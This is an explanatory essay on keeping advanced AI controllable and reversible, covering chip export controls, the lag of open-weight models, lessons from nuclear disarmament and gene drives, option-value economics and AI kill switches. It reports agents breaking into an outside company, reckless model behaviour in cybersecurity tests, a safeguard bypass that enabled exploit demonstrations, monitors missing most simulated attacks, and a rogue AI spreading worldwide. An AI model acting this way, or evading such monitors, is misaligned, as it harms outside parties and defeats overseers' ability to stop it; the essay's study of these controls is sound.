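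Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the type that sustains an explosion, and a weapon usually needs uranium in which that share is about 90 per cent. Enriching it that far takes thousands of centrifuges in a plant that is expensive to build and hard to hide. Supplier countries restrict exports of the material and equipment, and inspectors measure what goes in and out of declared plants. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) partly credit such controls for the rarity of catastrophes with weapons of mass destruction.

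Producing a pathogen takes hardly any raw material, because a small sample can grow into a large one. The scarce inputs are laboratory skill and, for someone without a sample, made-to-order DNA. Skill has mattered a great deal so far. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain and killed nobody. But universities teach these techniques to future vaccine makers, so governments can't ration the training as they ration uranium. DNA is easier to control because the companies that make it can screen customers and refuse orders for known pathogens. This works only if nearly all of them do it, since a buyer needs just one supplier that doesn't screen.

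Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that governments should control advanced AI chips as they control enriched uranium, to keep powerful AI from terrorists and small hostile states. They chose chips because data and methods, the other inputs to AI, are information and can cross a border unseen, while chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Chips also largely determine what an AI developer can achieve. The three cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests.

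Under one proposal, a seller of high-end chips would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were still there. Satellite images would reveal large undeclared data centres. Officials would also verify that old chips were scrapped and not secretly resold.

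The chips themselves could help by estimating their position from the time signals take to reach them from several known places. The estimate may be off by hundreds of kilometres but is usually good enough to tell which country a chip is in. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a chip in the wrong country should switch itself off, and that chips should need regular permission from their supplier to keep working. They accept that smugglers would defeat some of these measures. They also think rival powers would have reason to cooperate, as the United States once helped Russia secure its uranium because neither wanted terrorists to get it.

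### Where chips differ from uranium

Chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium because they can be designed to report their location and to stop working if stolen. But a company that gives up its chips after training a model still has the weights, while a state that gives up its enriched uranium cannot make a uranium bomb. Anyone who copies the weights gets the result of the training without needing the chips used for it.

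Hendrycks and colleagues know this, and say that weights which could help make weapons of mass destruction are "irreversibly proliferated" once published. Besides chip controls, they want an international agreement not to publish any model with the skill of an expert virologist, and better protection of unpublished weights against theft. Their plan is weakest where a developer in one country wants to publish a model that other countries consider dangerous, because tracking that developer's chips would not prevent publication.

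Another difference is that physics limits how little uranium a bomb can use. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as enough that someone might make a bomb. No such limit is known for AI, and the computing power needed for a given ability has fallen quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of leading models within a year (*Open-weight models*). Inspectors would therefore have to keep lowering the amount of hardware they count as dangerous, eventually to that of an ordinary gaming computer.

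The large number of chips also makes them hard to track. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing power has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If inspectors kept track of 99.9 per cent of ten million chips, they would still lose 10,000. That is far too few to train a leading model but enough to run about 250 copies of one the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. So chip tracking could limit who trains the most powerful models much better than it could limit who runs existing ones.

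Finally, people can use chips without possessing them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad. Knowing that a chip is in a licensed data centre in Malaysia doesn't reveal who is using it, so cloud companies would also have to check their customers. Uranium doesn't pose this problem, because a bomb-maker must physically have the material.

### Concentrated computers and scattered weights

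Very few companies own the hardware behind the leading AI models. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important AI developers, were renting nearly all of their computing power by the end of 2025. It estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic about 1.2 million, mainly from Google and Amazon. A handful of cloud companies could therefore stop most of either developer's work by closing its accounts.

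The sites are concentrated as well. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the 86 sites in the group's database accounted for an estimated 44 per cent of global AI computing power in September 2026. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of nearly 1.5 million H100 chips, by Epoch AI's estimate. A data centre like that draws more than a gigawatt of electricity, so nobody can hide it, and a power company could cut off its supply.

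This makes the closed models relatively easy to reach, but a great deal of hardware is still available to everyone else. OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest belongs to the same cloud companies, which rent it to customers who may run any model they like.

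The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models available to the public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a public closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached those scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind the best of those is probably greater.

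Other measures give longer lags than Raschka's three months, which is best read as the low end of the range. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity. In July the UK's AI Security Institute had put that gap at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with secret questions but four to six on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the larger figure may be closer to the truth.

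If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous ability, anyone will probably be able to download a comparable model three to ten months later. That is long enough to fix particular software flaws but hardly long enough to pass a law. Even so, if the same lag applies to METR's time horizons, which double about every 3.6 months, a model seven months behind the leader would manage tasks about a quarter as long.

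Open-weight models are already capable enough to do damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that one of them, GLM-5.3, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developer of a closed model could have blocked such requests for every customer the same day, but GLM-5.3's developer could not.

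Even so, cloud companies could shut down many of the running copies of the largest open-weight models. Few people own the 40 data-centre chips needed to run a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, so most users have to rent them, and cloud companies could refuse to host a model that governments considered dangerous. This wouldn't delete the files on private disks or stop organisations with their own hardware, and it would need the cooperation of cloud companies in every country with a large supply of these chips.

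## What can be undone, and the value of waiting

Fully reversing a technology means stopping it, undoing its effects and losing the know-how behind it. Even if cloud companies shut down every running copy of a dangerous AI model, the effects of what it had already done would remain, as would the methods for building another. All three parts of reversibility matter most to a government that must decide whether to allow a technology now or wait until it knows more.

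### Nuclear weapons and lost know-how

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. According to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*, President F. W. de Klerk ordered the destruction of six finished weapons and a seventh unfinished one in February 1990, and told parliament about them only in March 1993. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed later that year that the country had dismantled the programme. South African History Online reports that the government also destroyed about 12,000 documents, which people later explained as a way to keep any successor government from rebuilding the weapons. But South Africa kept the highly enriched uranium, the hardest ingredient to make, under inspection. NTI estimates that each weapon had held 50 to 60 kilograms of it.

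South Africa had never used its nuclear weapons, so there were no effects to undo. Hiroshima is a thriving city again, but nobody can bring back the 80,000 people who died there immediately.

It is less clear whether the know-how could disappear. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that designing the bomb takes tacit knowledge as well as the physics found in textbooks. People acquire tacit knowledge by practice and cannot fully write it down, as with riding a bicycle. If the designers retire without training successors, that knowledge is eventually lost, and anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to repeat something like the original invention.

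Their newspaper article of the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, gives the main evidence. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave their work top priority, yet they needed four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also took longer, although several of its scientists had worked on the first bomb. American designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that bomb design still needed human judgement, even with computer programs of up to a million lines. Only a few dozen designers were fully experienced, and that number was shrinking.

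The Soviet delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because the country also had to build a plutonium industry after a devastating war. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts contrary evidence from an American experiment in the 1960s. The weapons laboratory at Livermore chose three young physicists who knew nothing about bombs, gave them access only to unclassified material and asked for a credible design. They produced one, though only on paper. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, as South Africa to some extent did. A country whose designers have all retired therefore probably loses the ability to make compact and reliable warheads, but may still be able to make a bomb that destroys a city, so controls on uranium and plutonium remain necessary. In a critical review, Brian Martin notes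 that MacKenzie and Spinardi counted such controls as part of uninvention.

After the Cold War, US officials worried that the country was losing its nuclear weapons expertise. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes how senior officials lost interest in the weapons, nuclear careers in the armed forces dried up and experienced people left the laboratories. Critics called this "self-imposed structural disarmament", and the government stepped in to reverse it. Ritchie sees reversibility as a spectrum. A state that has dismantled its warheads but kept the components can rearm quickly, while one that has also closed its factories and lost its experts would need much longer, especially without a civil nuclear industry. No disarmament process can guarantee that a determined state will never rearm, but the longer rearming takes, the more warning other countries have.

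Slow relearning also has a drawback for supporters of disarmament. Some of them hope that countries without warheads could still deter one another because they could build new ones in a crisis. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the genie of nuclear knowledge ever be put back* quotes an analyst who doubts this, because bomb design is so hard to relearn after a long break. A government that agrees with him has a reason to keep its weapons.

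### Organisms that spread by themselves

A gene drive is a genetic change that can spread through a wild population even if it gives its carriers no advantage. Normally an animal passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so a carrier passes it to nearly all of its offspring.

With perfect copying and random mating, an animal can pass on a gene copy that lacks the drive only if it inherited two such copies, so the share of copies without the drive is squared each generation. If a release gives the drive to 1 per cent of the gene copies, the share without it falls from 99 per cent to 28 per cent after seven generations and to below 1 per cent after nine, which takes less than a year for many mosquitoes. Real populations are scattered and can evolve resistance, so a real drive would spread less smoothly.

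Gene drives are being developed mainly to fight malaria. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London used a drive that made females sterile to wipe out caged populations of a malaria mosquito within 7 to 11 generations. Nobody could recall such insects from the wild. Scientists have proposed releasing a second drive to overwrite the first, but it would have to reach every population the first had reached, and it would leave altered genes of its own. They have also designed drives that fade out after some generations, which are safer because they don't depend on anyone reaching the insects later.

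People can sometimes eliminate a dangerous organism from nature but not the knowledge of how to recreate it. A worldwide vaccination campaign had eradicated smallpox by 1980. In 2016 a Canadian team rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by post. Destroying the last laboratory samples of smallpox would therefore not rule out its return.

### Termination shock

Sunlight reflection is the easiest technology on the list to stop, but stopping it suddenly could do great harm. The sprayed particles offset warming without removing the greenhouse gases that cause it. Suppose those gases add 0.2°C of warming per decade, and operators spray just enough to cancel it for fifty years. If they then stop, much of the 1°C they had offset arrives in the following decade. Climate scientists call this rapid warming "termination shock". Farmers, animals and plants would have to adapt several times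 faster than if nobody had sprayed.

A planned ending would avoid the shock, because operators could reduce the spraying over several decades. But a war or an economic collapse might end it abruptly. In 2018 the climate researchers Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued that people could probably prevent this. The particles last long enough to allow some months of interruption, and several countries could keep spare aircraft ready to take over. Their argument is weakest for a global catastrophe that leaves no country able to fly the aircraft. The survivors would then face rapid warming on top of the first disaster, so humanity might not survive a catastrophe that it would have survived without the spraying.

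### What AI leaves behind

A developer can delete a model that it has kept private but not one that it has published. The distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge helps explain why this matters. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can store, copy and transfer by impersonal means, such as computer files. A file of model weights fits that definition. A virologist's practical skill is tacit and dies with the virologist, but a model that has learned some of that skill retains it for as long as anyone keeps the file. Training a better model still takes experienced engineers, so a long halt in AI development might erode the ability to train one, but it would not remove the models that people already had.

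AI also changes the people and institutions that use it, and deleting the models would not change them back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence in an "effectively irreversible" way without any AI system seizing power. According to the paper, economies and governments serve people tolerably well largely because they need people. In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of economic output and consumer spending is equal to about 70 per cent of it, so companies depend on ordinary people as both workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did most of this work, governments and companies would have less reason to care what people want. The paper compares this with states that live off oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens because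 they hardly tax them.

No one would have to plan this. A company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and a government that did so might fall behind other states. Attempts to protect people could also move the problem elsewhere. If a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend less on employers but entirely on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay rich for a long time while losing influence, which would make the change harder to notice. In the worst case, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems would outbid them.

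When a kind of work looks likely to be automated, companies have less reason to train people for it and students have less reason to choose it, even before AI can do it well. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, and it could make automation harder to reverse. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right about tacit knowledge, the lost skills would return slowly, which would also make it harder for a disarmed country to rearm. A hospital could switch off its diagnostic software in an afternoon, but if it had trained no radiologists for twenty years, it would still depend on AI, because training new ones would take many years and few people would be left to teach them.

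In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that the feedback in such scenarios only ever makes matters worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful resistance. He points out that people have often shaped new technologies, and expects AI to provoke serious conflict. The conflict might even begin before the most capable systems arrive, because people act on what they expect. A sound bank, for example, can fail if enough customers believe it is about to.

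Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, arguing that people who resisted would lose out to people who didn't, and that a government with AI-run police and surveillance could stop protests before they had any effect. This is plausible for a late stage, when employers and governments hardly need people, but much weaker for an early stage, when a strike can still close a factory and voters can still remove a government. Jedlička's objection therefore makes the outcome less certain and timing more important, since the process will be easiest to reverse before most of the harm has appeared.

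### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in general terms in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people rely on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. A British royal commission in the 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. It could recommend a remedy for the dust, but it could not foresee that people would rebuild their cities around the car until many of them had no other way to get to work.

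AI fits the second half of the dilemma better than the first. Writers named many of its possible harms decades ago, so people know more about what might go wrong than they did with cars. But they lack good evidence about which warnings are right. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, and advised people to prefer technologies they could still correct after finding a mistake.

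### What waiting is worth

Economists had already shown how to calculate option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, pointed out that irreversible decisions have an easily missed drawback: people can no longer act on what they learn afterwards. Arrow and Fisher were thinking of wild land, which nobody can restore once developers have built on it.

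Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 if people use it now. Later it will either bring a benefit of 100, with probability 0.9, or cause a loss of 500, with probability 0.1.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Use it now, with no way to stop | 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 | 50 |
| Wait, learn whether it is harmful, and use it only if it is safe | 0.9 × 100 | 90 |
| Use it now, and stop in time if it proves harmful | 10 + 0.9 × 100 | 100 |
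| Wait, learn nothing, and then use it anyway | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 | 40 |

If people will learn the truth in the meantime, waiting is worth 90, compared with 50 for starting at once, because it gives up a benefit of 10 to avoid an expected loss of 50. Someone who ignored learning would value waiting at only 40 and start at once. If people could stop in time anyway, they would have no reason to wait. If they can learn about the harm only by using the technology, waiting is worth 40, and using it now is better even when that is irreversible.

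Most real cases lie in between. With these numbers, waiting is worth 40 + 50s if it has a chance s of revealing the truth. That is better than irreversible use once s is above 0.2, so even a fairly low chance of learning the truth justifies waiting. Starting now is worth 50 + 50r if people have a chance r of stopping in time. That is better than waiting for certain knowledge only if r is above 0.8, so even a 70 per cent chance of being able to stop does not justify starting. A smaller possible loss would shift both thresholds in favour of starting.

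### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, the "disaster" arrives at a random time, and some of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back and suffer damage that grows as it improves. Their example of an irreversible use is ChatGPT in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it had clearly harmed pupils' learning.

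In the model, people learn simply because time passes. If μ<sub>0</sub> is the initial probability that a disaster is coming and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, the probability after t quiet years is

μ = μ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−λt</sup> / (μ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−λt</sup> + 1 − μ<sub>0</sub>)

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent probability of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they want to include lesser harms. They assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent.

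A sector should switch when its immediate gain is larger than the expected loss from being unable to switch back. In their numerical example, this means

Q<sub>N</sub> − Q<sub>O</sub> > μλη × [Q<sub>O</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) + (δ − 1)Q<sub>N</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>N</sub>)]

Q<sub>N</sub> and Q<sub>O</sub> are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, and g<sub>N</sub> and g<sub>O</sub> are their growth rates. The chance of a disaster in a given year is μλ, and η is the chance that the sector would be stuck, set here at one half. The expression in brackets is the present value of everything a stuck sector would lose. In it, δ is the damage as a multiple of the sector's output, from 1 in the safest sector to 5 in the most dangerous, and ρ is the discount rate, which reduces the value of future output by 4 per cent a year.

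The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. The table gives the formula's results for two versions of the new technology, assuming no disaster happens.

| | New technology grows by 2.6% a year | New technology grows by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors should switch | After about 18 years | After about 9 years |
| Share that should have switched after 20 years | 3% | 5% |
| Share that should have switched after 40 years | 78% | 30% |
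| All sectors should have switched | After about 43 years | After about 59 years |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption should start slowly and speed up only once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. More surprisingly, a faster-growing technology should take longer to spread through the whole economy. It does more damage if it turns out to be harmful, and it makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little in comparison. Both effects depend on the assumption that the damage is larger than the output. When Acemoglu and Lensman assumed smaller damage, faster growth led to faster adoption.

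Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too soon, because other people bear part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. AI that fills social media with false information could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for the platforms. A tax on each sector, equal to the expected damage to others, would correct both problems, but the government would need to know a great deal about every sector. A simpler rule would allow the technology in low-risk sectors and ban it from the most dangerous ones until people were more confident that it was safe.

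The model supports caution, but its adoption dates depend heavily on its assumptions. The discount rate has to be higher than the growth rate of the new technology, or the value of the future becomes infinite. The 3.8 per cent case is already close to that limit, where almost no adoption is optimal. Anyone who expects AI to raise growth to 10 per cent a year would need a different model. Disasters in the model reduce output but never kill everyone, and Acemoglu and Lensman admit that nobody knows the true values of the main parameters. People have adopted AI without waiting for these questions to be settled. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI launched in late 2022, reached 100 million users within two months.

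### Learning by using

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about harm as time passes, however little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and considers the opposite case, in which people discover harm only by using AI. The more they use it in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second period.

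Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, the possible harm is 5, and people value the second period at 90 per cent of the first. If they had nothing to learn, they should use AI only when the probability of harm is below 20 per cent. If they learn by using it and can stop, they should use it fully up to a probability of about 32 per cent, and accept an expected loss at first for the sake of what they find out. If they can't stop, they should use it fully only below about 12 per cent. At 20 per cent, the best choice is to start with half. (These figures come from the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 draft, which prints one of the thresholds with a wrong sign.)

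AI probably involves both kinds of learning. The cybersecurity tests of 2026 revealed reckless behaviour in models, which fits Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that learning does not require wide adoption, although the tests were not confined to the laboratory and harmed outside companies. Effects on schools, jobs and elections hardly appear until many people use a system, which fits Gans's assumption better. A government could therefore reasonably allow AI in schools on a trial basis while requiring long laboratory tests of a model's knowledge of pathogens.

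Existential risks allow no trial and error, so using a technology can warn of them only if smaller accidents come first and people act on those accidents. In a 2024 commentary, Gans urged governments to find ways to make AI adoption more reversible, possibly by reforming institutions and infrastructure. Greater reversibility would be valuable under either theory of learning. For example, a hospital that kept some of its radiologists in practice would pay more every year but could stop using its software if it had to.

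### Precaution and the cost of delay

Many legal systems deal with uncertain dangers through a precautionary principle. In its strong form, the principle requires people who create a risk to prove that it is acceptable, and it lets regulators act without evidence that harm is likely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that this form is "literally paralyzing", because every choice creates some risk, including the choice to do nothing. For example, the strong principle would forbid the use of gene drives against malaria because nobody has proved them safe, but it would also forbid banning them, because a ban would leave people exposed to a disease that kills about 600,000 people a year.

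Sunstein later proposed narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should be willing to pay to keep the option of preventing it later. In the earlier example, waiting to learn is worth 90 and irreversible use is worth 50, so they should pay up to 40 for that option. He argued that regulators should also take special precautions against the worst case when a harm might be catastrophic, because people tend to give too little weight to a small chance of an enormous loss and because sometimes nobody has a sound basis for assigning any probability.

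These principles are much more useful than the strong one, but delay can also do irreversible harm. Suppose the technology in the example is a medicine, and the deaths it would have prevented during the wait count as a loss of 45. Waiting is then worth 45 and using the medicine now is worth 50, so the government should allow it, even though its use is irreversible and has a one in ten chance of doing great harm. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observed that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time moves only forwards. He distinguished the loss of flexibility, which option value measures, from the loss of something unique. The death of a patient waiting for a medicine is a loss of the second kind, and so is the extinction of a species by a gene drive.

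Deaths caused by delay are as permanent as deaths caused by haste, but a society that has waited too long can still change its policy, which is impossible after extinction. This is a good reason to accept more harm from delay when extinction is a realistic possibility, but it doesn't justify every delay. If nobody learned anything during a ten-year pause and the technology became no easier to stop, society would lose ten years of benefits and face the same risk at the end. People who propose a pause therefore need to explain what they expect to learn or build during it.

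## How AI could be switched off, from one program to the whole world

During a pause, people could build a reliable off switch, meaning any way to halt a system quickly. Bills and news reports usually call it a "kill switch". In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg, who runs an AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley. He says a factory has one big switch that shuts off all its machines, but for AI such a switch is "more of an aspiration than a reality". Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks the idea of a single switch is misleading because AI consists of so many connected technologies.

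### What makes a system hard to stop

Six properties can make any system hard to switch off: speed, invisibility, redundancy, dependence, defence and expansion. A single property can be sufficient if it is strong enough.

A fast system can do damage before anyone reacts. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, made millions of unwanted trades and lost over $400 million in about 45 minutes, even though the firm controlled the computers running the software. People also don't stop a system if they haven't noticed its power or the harm it does. Factories used asbestos for decades before most people knew it was killing workers.

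Redundancy means a system keeps working when one of its parts fails. Engineers design many online services to continue even if a whole data centre loses power. Dependence means stopping a system hurts the people who rely on it, which gives them a reason to keep it running. Governments rescued large banks in 2008 because letting them fail would have hurt many others. Defence covers anything that protects a system from people who want to stop it, including weapons, computer security, lawyers and public sympathy. Expansion, through copying or growth, often brings other properties with it. A system that spreads gains spare copies, and exponential growth is easy to miss until it is very fast.

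AI developers have commercial reasons to build in speed, redundancy and dependence. Customers want a service that responds at once, never breaks down and does work they would otherwise do themselves. Developers gain less from the other three properties, which are more likely to come from mistakes, criminals or a system pursuing its own goals. Dependence may therefore become a problem well before any AI resists shutdown. It can be emotional as well as economic, because people who think of a chatbot as a friend may object to switching it off even if it does no useful work.

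### From one agent to the internet

How much these properties matter depends on how much AI someone is trying to stop. The speeds in the table are rough and are measured from when someone gives the order.

| Target | What to cut | Who can cut it | Speed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Its computing power and passwords | Whoever deployed it | Seconds | An unfinished task |
| A customer's account | That customer's access to the model | The developer or cloud company | Minutes | One customer's work stops |
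| A company's model | Everyone's access to the model | The developer, perhaps on a government's orders | Minutes to hours | Every user loses the model |
| A data centre | Its power or network connection | The owner, the power company or a government | Minutes to hours | Everything else in the building stops too |
| Chips that need permission to run | The signal that gives permission | Whoever issues the signal | Minutes to weeks, depending on how long each permission lasts | All work on those chips stops |
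| The internet | The connections between networks | Nobody alone | Unknown | Banks, emergency services and much else fail |

Stopping one agent is easy. In RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, explains that whoever deployed an agent can deny it the computing power it needs. Companies already sell tools for stopping agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs.

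Knowing when to use the switch is harder, particularly for a company that runs thousands of agents. OpenAI changed its procedure after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff if one seems to be doing something dangerous. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An alert alone might not have been enough, since staff had let the tests continue after a monitoring tool raised one in June. The new procedure also requires staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, so the agents stop if staff are still unsure.

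OpenAI's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the half-hour wait. Software can do a lot of damage in half an hour. At the rate Knight Capital was losing money, it would have lost more than $250 million in that time.

An automatic switch works only if its monitor detects the misbehaviour that should trigger it. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. According to Axios, the monitor caught 8 of the attacks every time and missed 20 of them every time. A switch that relied on this monitor would therefore have failed to respond to at least half of the attacks. The testers had specially designed the attacks, so the result doesn't show how often the monitor would miss ordinary misbehaviour. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, only some of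 which the company has fixed.

### The suspension of two models in June

A developer can close a customer's account almost as easily as it can stop an agent, if it knows which customer to cut off. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic could not tell. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model that allowed the model to identify software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The US Commerce Department responded by barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so in June 2026 it suspended both models for everybody. The department lifted the restrictions later that month, and Anthropic restored the models.

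This is the best evidence so far that a government can get a leading model switched off worldwide, even without a law written for the purpose. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over the most advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it. The shutdown was also much broader than the order. A company that cannot tell which of its users an order covers has to cut off all of them. Even cutting off every user would have failed if Anthropic had published the model's weights.

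### Cutting off a data centre

If a developer can't or won't act, someone else can cut off the building where the model runs. Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, told Hall that a local cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial", because "You literally unplug a cable." This requires defenders to know where the system is running.

The building's other customers would lose their service as well. Papernot expects this disruption to grow as businesses and public institutions automate more of their work, which will make it harder to stop an AI by cutting off its computing power. A hospital can limit the disruption by arranging for its software to move to another site if one closes. But the more easily all software can move, including the AI, the less a government achieves by closing one building.

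Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist in Canberra, distinguishes a centralised AI system, which its operator can stop both in theory and in practice, from systems with permission to act on other people's software and machines. Stopping everything is much harder with the second kind. Papernot gives the example of an AI that spreads a computer worm. Defenders would have to stop every copy at once, device by device, so they would have a strong reason to look for a weak point that the devices share.

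### Chips that need permission to run

The chips could provide that weak point. Nitzberg suggests that every data-centre chip could be made to stop working unless it received a message from the authorities each minute. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, proposed a similar "operating license" for AI chips. Slashdot reported in February of that year on another version, in which a regulator would periodically renew each chip's licence, and the chip would stop or slow down if its licence expired.

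A chip that runs only while it receives a signal is safer than one that runs until it receives a signal to stop, because it stops if a fault or an attacker blocks the signal. Many trains use the same principle and brake automatically if the driver lets go of a handle.

The drawback is that chips will sometimes stop when they shouldn't. Suppose each chip needs a message every minute, and each message has a one in a million chance of getting lost. A data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about 144 of them a day to these faults. If a chip stopped only after missing three messages in a row, independent faults would almost never stop one, and a deliberate shutdown would still take only about three minutes. But faults can have a common cause. If the office that issued the messages lost power, every chip that relied on it would stop at once. Messages that let a chip run for a month would prevent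 this, but a dangerous system could then keep running for up to a month after the regulator refused to renew its licence.

Criminals or hostile states might also try to use the switch, a danger that Slashdot raised in its report. Slashdot also described a plan to make several parties approve risky training runs. Regulators could require similar agreement before anyone switched chips off, just as two officers must turn their keys to launch a missile, but every extra party would slow the response to an emergency.

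Versions of the mechanism already exist, but the Center for a New American Security thinks they need hardening against sophisticated attacks, and that countries would have to agree to put the mechanism in all cutting-edge chips. Older chips would still be a problem because they lack it. Emberson estimates that the world's AI computing power is growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. If that continued and every new chip had the mechanism from today, controlled chips would supply about 70 per cent of the total after one year and 91 per cent after two. The older chips would still supply as much computing power as the whole world has today, except for what was lost as chips wore out.

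### RAND's three last resorts

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, asked what the United States could do if everything else failed. He assumed that an AI outside human control had spread around the world, or soon would, and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He chose three measures that might have a worldwide effect and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice.

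The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics and power grids on the ground. Vermeer estimated that covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses might take about 150 explosions. The result would be uncertain, because buildings shield the equipment inside them and the only full test would be a real attack. The pulses could also destroy the power and communications that people would need to survive and fight back, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for the start of a war. He concluded that the option may not be viable. If people knew where the AI was running, cutting the power there would be better.

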